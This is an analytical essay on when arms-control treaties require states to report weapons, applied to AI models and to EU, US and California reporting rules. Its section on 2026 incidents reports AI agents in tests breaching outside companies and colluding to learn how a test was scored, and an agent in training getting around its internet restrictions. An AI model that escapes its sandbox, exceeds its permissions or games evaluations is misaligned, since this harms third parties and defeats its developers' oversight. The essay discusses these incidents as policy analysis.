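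Historians disagree about Saddam's motive. Coe and Vaynman follow research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the older view that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have forbidden weapons. But Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses. The two accounts still agree that full disclosure would have helped an enemy, even though Iraq had no forbidden weapons to disclose.

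Britain had a similar worry between the world wars. France wanted inspections as part of any agreement on armies and air forces. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material had become, and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This case counts against the claim that openness reassures, since an honest report would have alarmed France and encouraged Britain's enemies.

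Coe and Vaynman argue that the naval treaties succeeded because spies and newspapers could monitor large warships without inspections. The Admiralty accepted that it might miss small excesses of tonnage but thought it would easily detect a large one. Its later mistake about the Bismarck showed that it was overconfident.

Other scholars doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that governments have often pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. A state that expects to win an arms race may not want to end it, however good the inspections are. Coe and Vaynman reply that even such a state should prefer to get its advantage as cheaply as possible. Their reply works if the state wants the advantage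 itself, but less well if it wants its rival to waste money, because a deal would prevent that waste.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that the two sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can usefully discuss enforcing it. This seems a fair description of recent relations between Russia and the West. Russia stopped sending its Vienna Document data after the invasion of Ukraine, although the document required no more openness than before. The model can partly explain this, because the same data become more dangerous to their owner as war becomes more likely. But it is of little use for understanding a government that has lost interest in the settlement itself.

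### When states choose to reveal a weapon

Some weapons lose far more from disclosure than others. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, observe that a new tank or missile still works if the enemy knows about it, whereas a "clandestine capability" may stop working altogether. For example, if a country can disable its enemy's missiles through a software flaw, the enemy can fix the flaw once it finds out. But a secret weapon can't deter anyone, so its owner has to choose between revealing it to influence a rival now and keeping it secret for a war.

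Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, finds that states are more likely to reveal such a capability when they could replace it and when the rival would have trouble countering it. Long explained the reasoning in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast interview. A state can safely reveal one technique among many if the enemy would need years to respond. It will guard a unique technique that the enemy could defeat with a quick repair. In the cases in between, the state has to make a harder guess about how long the repair would take.

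Two cases from the early 1980s show the extremes of how much a state can lose by revealing a capability. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long write that the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weakness quite easily, so the United States kept the programme secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet air defence forces could then tell that their conversations were being intercepted. But the ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was not unique, and the Soviet forces, a large and slow bureaucracy, would have had to change their radios and procedures to stop it.

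The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. In a major war, a state will use whatever it has. In a crisis, it can reveal a capability to make the other side back down, but Long warned that the rival may then fix the exposed weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thought revealing a capability was most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival decides to build.

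The main example is the American hunt for Soviet nuclear-missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track them well, but it kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have ended the advantage by building quieter submarines. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy man, revealed the secret anyway. The Soviet Union developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find them, and this time American admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They believed the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build truly quiet submarines even if it knew about the problem. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

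The critics mostly complicate this theory. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a state can reveal a weapon's capability and still hide its technical data, for instance by announcing only that it can hit a ship at a certain distance. He adds that secrecy also has a military disadvantage, since crews who can't practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, debate another danger, that sensitive technology may spread.

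A state may also reveal a secret weapon to make a rival spend money on defences or countermeasures, a strategy Thomas Mahnken discusses in CSBA's *Selective Disclosure*. Deception can serve the same purpose. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that American stealth aircraft worked but apparently fed it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them.

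The disclosures discussed so far are voluntary, and much of their value comes from choosing the date, a choice that a treaty deadline would take away. Governments are therefore likely to accept early reporting for weapons they would soon have shown off anyway, but to resist it for a software flaw or a listening device. Russia, for example, chose to announce Avangard long before it had to exhibit the weapon. A state might even use an early report to deceive a rival, by declaring a prototype it does not intend to build in numbers and waiting for the rival to pay for a defence.

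Holmes's distinction suggests a compromise. The date of a report and its level of detail are separate choices, so a treaty could require early reports with little detail. A state might lose less by reporting in 2027 that it is developing a longer-range missile than by disclosing the missile's full dimensions in 2035. The naval treaty of 1936 required reports that were both early and detailed. Less detailed early reports would protect the design better, but they would also be harder to check.

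### What other states could do with the time

The first argument for earlier reports is that, without them, states may act on bad guesses about each other's weapons. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, they cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States had decided to speed up its own missile programmes.

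A truthful yearly count of missiles in service would have calmed part of this fear. But the most alarming numbers were forecasts, and only a report on production plans could have corrected them, because a count of existing missiles is a poor guide to how many a factory will build in the next three years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, probably would not have supplied an honest report, since he was boasting about Soviet missile production at the time and benefited from the exaggeration.

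Earlier reports could also let other states object before a project gains too many supporters. After ten years of development, a weapon has factories, a budget, officers whose careers depend on it and politicians who want the jobs. Early objection succeeded in 1995, when Human Rights Watch published details of American programmes for laser weapons that could blind soldiers. That autumn the Pentagon changed its policy and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. In October, states adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them widely.

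The example is encouraging, but the circumstances were favourable. Blinding lasers had limited military value and horrified the public. States also kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. The information came from campaigners in a country with a free press.

A less encouraging example is missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968. Critics warned that the Soviet Union would copy them and that both sides would then fear a first strike more. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution that urged a mutual halt. The first of these missiles still entered service that June, and the Soviet Union began testing its own in 1973. Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

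Nearly two years passed between the first tests and deployment, and everyone who needed to know about the weapon knew. But the critics lacked the influence to stop a programme that the Pentagon wanted. An objection in 1965, before the main contracts, might have had a better chance. Still, the case shows that a report can give critics an opportunity to object without giving them the influence to succeed.

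When a technology has civilian uses, reporting is easier for states to accept than a ban. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. A state that only has to report its work can continue both its military and civilian projects.

### Drones that change within weeks

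The problem of timing looks different in Ukraine, where officers on both sides describe adaptations that reach the front within weeks. Both armies use enormous numbers of small drones, and each tries to jam the other's radio links. When one side learns to jam a frequency, the other changes it. In 2024 Russian units began using significant numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which makes radio jamming useless against them, and Ukrainian workshops soon produced their own.

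If a new version of a drone appears every six weeks, eight versions could be introduced and replaced between one yearly declaration and the next. By the time a neighbour read about the latest one in December, troops might have stopped using it. The Vienna Document wouldn't cover these drones anyway, because its categories are limited to large equipment such as tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters.

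Moving the reporting trigger to an earlier stage would hardly help. A tank spends years as a prototype, but a drone team may solder a new antenna on Monday, test it on Wednesday and send it to a unit on Friday. The same few people do the research, testing and fielding. Requiring a report for each new version would create a lot of paperwork, and soldiers in a war would ignore the rule.

A state could more sensibly report its capacity, such as how many drones its factories can make in a month or how many units it has trained to use them. These figures change more slowly than the drones do. Ukraine's government says the country made about two million drones in 2024, and a neighbour would probably learn more from that number than from a technical description of any particular model. However, a yearly total would not reveal a sudden technical advance, such as the fibre-optic cable.

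### The 9M729 missile

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile shows how much an earlier reporting rule might have changed when a state was apparently determined to hide its actions. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

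The negotiators had solved the monitoring problem in a way that fits Coe and Vaynman's model. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the final approach included a sensor at a single missile plant that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last declared missiles were eliminated, and from then on each side relied on its own intelligence.

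| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2000s | Russia begins flight tests of the missile at Kapustin Yar, according to American intelligence |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter privately with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of violating the treaty |
| 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests, according to American intelligence |
| Early 2017 | American officials say that Russia has deployed the missile |
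| November 2017 | The United States publicly names the missile as the 9M729 |
| January 2019 | Russia displays the launcher and the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers |
| 2 August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

The dates of the tests and the deployment come from American officials, who published very little of their evidence. The treaty allowed a state to test a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said he thought Russia had first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. Each series could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

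Russia denied this. For several years its officials said the Americans hadn't made clear which missile they meant. After the United States published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but maintained that it complied with the treaty. At the display in January 2019, a Russian general said the 9M729 was an improved version of an existing missile, with a stronger warhead and better guidance, and that its maximum range was 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies stayed away, arguing that nobody could determine a missile's range by looking at it. Russia also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

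Later evidence has made Russia's figure of 480 kilometres harder to believe. In October 2025 Reuters reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine more than 20 times since August and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Photographs of the debris showed parts marked with the missile's designation. Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in the claim, but a missile limited to 480 kilometres could not have reached some of the places Ukraine says it hit.

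A better reporting rule could have connected the two series of tests. The treaty let a state test a naval cruise missile on land without announcing the launch or identifying the missile. A better rule would have required each side to report every ground launch of a cruise missile, with the missile's designation, its launcher and the distance flown. Russia would then have had to name the 9M729 in both series, which would have revealed the violation, or give a false name in at least one. American intelligence had apparently watched both series, so the United States could have challenged a specific false statement in about 2010 instead of spending years arguing over which missile it meant.

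An exhibition before deployment would also have helped somewhat. If Russia had been obliged to show the missile itself in 2016, foreign engineers could have measured its body and estimated how much fuel it held, which would have been better evidence than the canister Russia showed in 2019. But Russia could have shown a different missile, and checking for that would have required the inspections that ended in 2001.

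The rest was concealment, which a different reporting date would not have prevented. The treaty already banned the 9M729 from its first long-range test, years before it entered service, so the rule did not apply too late. If Coats was right, Russia designed its tests to hide a violation, and a state that does this will also falsify a report. Its report on entry into service would probably have described a slightly improved missile with a legal range of 480 kilometres.

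The United States also had warning. It suspected Russia several years before raising the matter with it, and publicly accused it more than two years before reporting the deployment. The United States was slow to publish the missile's name and never published most of its proof, presumably to protect the satellites, intercepts or people that had supplied it. Green and Long describe this choice, but here the accuser had to make it. A formal record of launches could have helped by letting the United States point to Russia's own declarations without revealing as much about how it knew they were false.

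## What would count as entry into service for an AI model?

The 9M729 missile, whose range Russia and the United States disagreed about for years, had a first test flight and a day when the first unit received it. An AI model's developer also knows when training started, when the tests ended and when the first customer logged in. But none of these dates obviously matches the day a weapon enters service, because people can use a model at several of these points and it can do damage at some of them.

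Read literally, entry into service would mean the day armed forces receive the model for operational use. This definition works for tanks because a tank has little effect on anyone until a unit has it. Whether it works for AI depends on what a model can do before that day.

### From the first training run to military use

A large language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. This can take months on tens of thousands of chips. Unlike a half-built ship, a partly trained model can be used, because engineers regularly save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, and can load and run any of them. A checkpoint from halfway through will usually be weaker than the final model, but it may already be better than the developer's previous model.

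Pretraining also takes the place of much of factory production. A missile's prototypes are built before its production line starts, so START I could set a deadline at the departure of the twentieth prototype. Once a developer has trained a model, every further copy is the same file, so there is no production stage left to report.

A freshly pretrained model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it to be useful, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some models work as agents, taking a series of actions such as running programs or sending requests over a network. An agent actually takes these actions during training, normally inside a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. It learns by practising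 what its developer wants it to do, whereas a shipyard can fit out a destroyer without firing its guns.

Developers test a model to measure what it can do and to search for dangerous abilities. This looks like the part of development most similar to a missile programme, but a missile test uses up the missile, and satellites may see it. An AI developer can run thousands of tests in an afternoon without producing any sign that a foreign government could detect. The tested model may also be identical to the one that people use the next morning, whereas many prototype tanks differ from the version that enters service.

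Internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model, is the first stage that is more like service than preparation, but its start is hard to date. Suppose ten researchers try a new model in March, 200 engineers use it in April, and in May the company lets it change code in live systems without human approval. May is probably the most important date, because the model's actions can then take effect before anyone checks them. A company that wanted to delay a report could still describe all three months as a test.

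Release outside the company resembles an export, and it usually has a clear date because companies announce it. A company can later withdraw a model if it keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access over the internet, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them and they can't be recalled. The UN Register lets readers compare an exporter's report with an importer's, but a download leaves neither government with a record.

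Military fielding matches the literal meaning of entry into service. If an army builds a model into a drone, fielding is easy to date because a unit receives the drone on a particular day. Software for a planning staff is harder to date. A ministry might sign a contract in January and install the model in March, and its officers might start relying on it in the autumn. Some of them may have used the public version the year before.

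An invented example shows how far apart these dates can be.

| Date | What happens | Who can use the model | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Pretraining begins | Engineers, once there is a usable checkpoint | A data centre drawing a lot of power |
| May 2027 | Reinforcement learning begins | Engineers | Nothing |
| July 2027 | Staff adopt the model for daily work | The company | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
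| October 2027 | The company sells access | Customers, possibly including soldiers | A public announcement |
| February 2028 | A defence ministry installs a copy on its classified network | Military planners | Perhaps a contract notice |
| November 2028 | An army unit receives drones that run a smaller version | Soldiers in the field | The drones, but not their software |

Under the literal reading, the model enters service in February 2028 at the earliest. By then the company has been using it for seven months and may well have trained its successor.

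### Copies, customers and new types

A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it to a military base in under three minutes. The Vienna Document's yearly deployment plans suit tanks because an army can't field a new tank within days of deciding to. A ministry could start using a model that already runs on a company's computers in roughly that time, although approving it, connecting it to military data and training its users would take longer.

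Copying also makes numerical limits meaningless. A ceiling of 500 launchers restrains a state because each additional launcher costs money and has a physical location, whereas another copy of a model costs almost nothing. The number of copies that can run at once depends on the number of chips, which inspectors could at least count.

It is hard to say which models are military, because the same weights can serve a hospital, a bank and an artillery headquarters. If any use by soldiers is enough, a declaration would have to cover most of the leading commercial models. But a defence ministry could rely heavily on a commercial model and declare nothing if only models trained for the armed forces count. A state could declare the use instead of the model, for example by reporting that its air force uses a language model to sort intelligence reports. But this would disclose how its headquarters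 works, which it may want to protect more than the name of a product anyone can buy.

Updates make any rule about new types hard to apply to AI models. Inspectors could apply New START's rule by measuring a missile, but no comparable measurement exists for a model. A short period of extra training may slightly change nearly all of a model's parameters while leaving its behaviour much the same. A developer can also make a model far more capable without changing its parameters, by connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing time for each question.

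A digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, would show whether two copies of a model are identical. It wouldn't show whether a difference matters, because changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint. A state required to report every changed file would send other governments many notices about trivial updates, but if it had to report only important changes, it would decide for itself which ones were important.

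### Work that needs no release

Companies' own figures suggest that internal deployment already has large effects. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, states in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

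OpenAI, its main American rival, claims in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

All these figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. A share of code is a weak measure of influence, since a thousand routine lines may matter less than one decision about what to try next. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had required human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the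 engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Still, the point holds even if the companies' claims are partly wrong. If a model does a tenth of the work on its successor, a report made only at release describes a stage the developer has already moved past.

Some of the work also reaches the public before the model does. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model and warned that the results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Other models may never be released. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Unlike a cancelled army helicopter, whose prototypes end up in a museum, a shelved model remains available for the company to run whenever it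 likes.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

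The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. New START's usual five-day deadline would have passed on 18 July, before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. A rule for AI incidents would have to count from the day of discovery, which would give careless developers more time to report.

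Anthropic took longer to disclose its own cases. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July the company acknowledged that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed another incident in September, according to Reuters.

Training has also caused incidents. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and paused much of its other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

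In these cases the models reached outside systems while their developers were testing or training them, so a model can do harm without a customer or soldier using it. Weapon prototypes have caused accidents too, but a missile that goes off course in a test usually comes down inside an area the government has cleared. It's less clear that earlier declarations would have prevented these incidents. If OpenAI had given notice that it had begun training a model, Hugging Face would still not have known to expect an attack. Better isolation and quicker detection would have helped more.

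The incidents are weaker evidence about military systems. The companies had set many of these agents hacking tasks, some of the tests contained mistakes, and the agents reached computers, not weapons. Armed forces may isolate their tests better or worse than the companies did, but they publish too little for outsiders to know. Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern* reports that Laurent Gisel, head of the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked people to imagine the risk if such unpredictable agents became part of a weapon system. His worry about future weapons is reasonable, but the autonomous weapons he described as decades old, such as ships' defences against incoming missiles, do one narrow job and have little in common with a general-purpose agent.

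### Adapting the Vienna Document

Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, avoids some of these problems by focusing on hardware. He thinks states are unlikely to let others examine their military AI software because that could reveal its weaknesses, and he notes that experts are unsure how to test it reliably. In his example, a state puts self-navigating drones on its border, and its neighbours may care less about how well the drones navigate than about why they are there and whether the state's intentions have changed.

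He therefore picks the parts of the Vienna Document that could work without opening the software.

| Part of the Vienna Document | Miotto's version for AI | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defence planning (Chapter II) | Voluntary details on budgets, research, AI-equipped weapons and new doctrines | During research and development, with some estimates up to five years ahead |
| Hazardous incidents (Chapter III) | Quick explanations through named contacts, and a shared record of incidents | After a malfunction |
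| Demonstrations (Chapter IV) | Showings of new types of major weapons that use AI | Once a state deploys the weapon |

Under the defence-planning measure, states could also question each other about the information and discuss it at the OSCE's seminars on military doctrine. The incident measure is for cases such as a drone that crosses a border because its navigation fails. A quick explanation might stop the neighbouring state from treating the crossing as an attack. Miotto's examples involve equipment in use, but a drone that strayed during a test would presumably need the same explanation.

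A state might hold a demonstration in which foreign officers watch an armoured vehicle plan its own route, without having to share the algorithm or the training data. Miotto expects some governments to welcome the chance to show off. That's plausible, but a government that wants to impress its rivals will choose an easy route, and one that wants to hide its progress can show an older version of the software.

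Miotto's proposal is modest, which probably improves its chances of being adopted. He excludes observation of military activities because he considers it too intrusive, and he doesn't ask for software inspections. He points out that OSCE states agreed on sixteen voluntary cyber security measures between 2013 and 2016, some of which covered information governments are usually reluctant to share.

But his demonstrations would miss many important changes. An army that installed self-navigation software in 300 old tanks could argue that it had no new type to show, because the tanks' guns, weight and outline would be the same. States could fix this by agreeing that a major change in autonomy creates a new type, but they would then have to define a major change.

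General-purpose models are a larger gap, because Miotto covers only "narrow" AI, meaning programs that perform particular tasks, in the kinds of equipment the Vienna Document already covers. He excludes warships and nuclear command systems. A language model that drafts plans at a headquarters is not part of a tank or aircraft, so it might appear only in the defence-planning exchange, if at all. A company's internal use of its own model would not appear anywhere. His approach suits a drone's navigation software much better than the models behind the incidents of 2026.

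Updating the Vienna Document is also politically difficult. Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, had already suggested a workshop on military technologies among the participating states. He explained that Russia opposed an update without a wider settlement with NATO, while NATO saw no need to link the two. Since then Russia has stopped sending its yearly data. Miotto accepts that an update is unlikely soon and wants states to adopt the measures voluntarily, inside or outside Europe. The first to do so would probably be friendly governments, which have the least reason to fear one another's drones.

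### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also made promises about military AI in other forums. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by late that year, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The declaration applies throughout a system's life, including development. States promise to test their systems rigorously, and to monitor those that keep learning or updating to check that important safety features don't degrade.

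The declaration deals with updates more directly than the Vienna Document does, but mostly as a matter between a state and its own officials. It requires documentation that the state's "relevant defense personnel" can audit, but doesn't give foreign governments the same access. Endorsing states promise other countries only "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Each system should also have "explicit, well-defined uses", a requirement that is easy to meet for a program that recognises tanks in photographs but harder for a model that can answer almost any question.

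The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have addressed similar issues since 2023. The outcome document of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, calls for responsible design "from the earliest planning stages" and for states to consider risk assessments before deployment (REAIM 2026). It also recommends keeping records throughout a system's life and having a way to report incidents.

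Its voluntary confidence-building measures include sharing information on national policies and legal reviews, exchanging visits to facilities where feasible, and considering arrangements for communication in a crisis. A state could do all of this without naming any AI system or saying when its forces had received one. Other governments would learn how the state reviews new weapons, which is useful if they trust it to follow its own procedures.

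Support has fallen as the text has become more concrete. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it on 5 February, and the United States and China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* (The Straits Times). *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45 endorsing states, not including Russia or Israel. More than 60 had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul. RSIS (2026) considers it unclear whether there will be another summit. The UN General Assembly's own discussions on military AI were due to begin with an informal meeting in June 2026, according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (Just Security, 2026).

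### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons could still produce binding law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

American and Russian diplomats pushed for heavy cuts to the draft on the last day of a round of talks in Geneva in September 2026, according to a Washington Post report summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). The negotiators removed requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The predictability requirement would have affected work well before fielding, because a state has to test a weapon to find out whether it behaves predictably.

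The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference instead gave government experts two years to work on an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop".

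Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the development and use of the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such a treaty could apply before a weapon entered service, and states might eventually add a duty to report. But it would apply to weapons, so it would probably cover a general-purpose model only once someone started building the model into a weapon.

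## At what stage do AI laws and treaty proposals require a report?

While the talks on autonomous weapons continue, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report on their most powerful models. An American executive order also required such reports until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The duty to report starts at different points under these rules, from the decision to train a model to its release, and the rules mostly do not cover armed forces.

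All four use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. The EU sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP and the American rules at 10²⁶. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion word fragments would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would have to notify the EU, but the model would fall below the threshold in the California and New York laws.

### Two weeks' notice in the European Union

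The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, if the amount of computation used to train it reaches the Act's threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros and that the rule would at first affect only a handful of companies.

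The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition can make the notice due much earlier. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanation, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing power in advance. A company that reserves 30,000 chips for four months can calculate the same day whether its model will meet the threshold, so its notice may be due before training starts.

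The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. The company may also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects that argument, the stricter rules apply. The Commission can also designate a model that a company hasn't reported. It must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets, so the public should eventually learn which models are listed but not how their developers trained them. Developers of listed models must report serious incidents without undue delay.

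The Act is less clear about models that a company never sells. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A strict reading would postpone every notice until release and leave the words "will be met" with almost no effect. It seems more sensible to read the two provisions together, so that a company planning to sell its model must give early notice. But a company that plans to let only its own engineers use a model has a fairly good argument that it need not notify anyone.

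Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. A model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies is therefore still covered. The exclusion refers to AI systems and doesn't mention models, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a general-purpose model trained only for a defence ministry. In practice, the Act probably wouldn't apply to such a model.

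### The American order that covered planned training

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required reports at an earlier stage of development than any law now in force. It told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general-purpose model that could threaten security. The companies had to report any ongoing or planned training, how they protected it against attack, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

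The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and total computing power. At its full theoretical speed, such a cluster needs about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The government would therefore have known where a large training run could take place before anyone had planned one, much as START I required a state to declare a new missile factory before the first missile left it. Commerce also had to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The United States could then have learned about some foreign training runs without a declaration from any foreign government.

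Commerce carried out part of this. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to, and collected their answers. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, by the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would have had to report any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions. After a quarter with something to report, a company would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new. Commerce thought the rule would affect no more than 15 companies.

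Because notices were due quarterly, a company that decided on 1 May to start a short run on 1 June could have finished it before the July notice was due. But large runs take more than a month to prepare, so companies would probably have had to report most of them in advance under the six-month horizon.

The US Commerce Department wanted to know which models the American defence industry could use, whether they were reliable, and whether the government should encourage companies to build more. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models. These reasons had little to do with reassuring other countries, and the department was to keep all answers confidential.

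The proposed rule contained no exception for a company that trained a model for the Pentagon. The White House (2024) addressed the government's own national security systems separately, in a memorandum that October with a classified annex. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so its only result was the survey.

### Reports on release in California

The main duty in California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies at release. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

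The basic report is short and gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where developers report directly to regulators.

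Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to help develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore use a model internally for a year, and let outside testers examine it, without publishing a report on it.

A second duty covers part of this period. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The company may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Because they summarize assessments rather than list models, officials might learn that a company considers its internal use safe without learning how many models it has or when it trained them.

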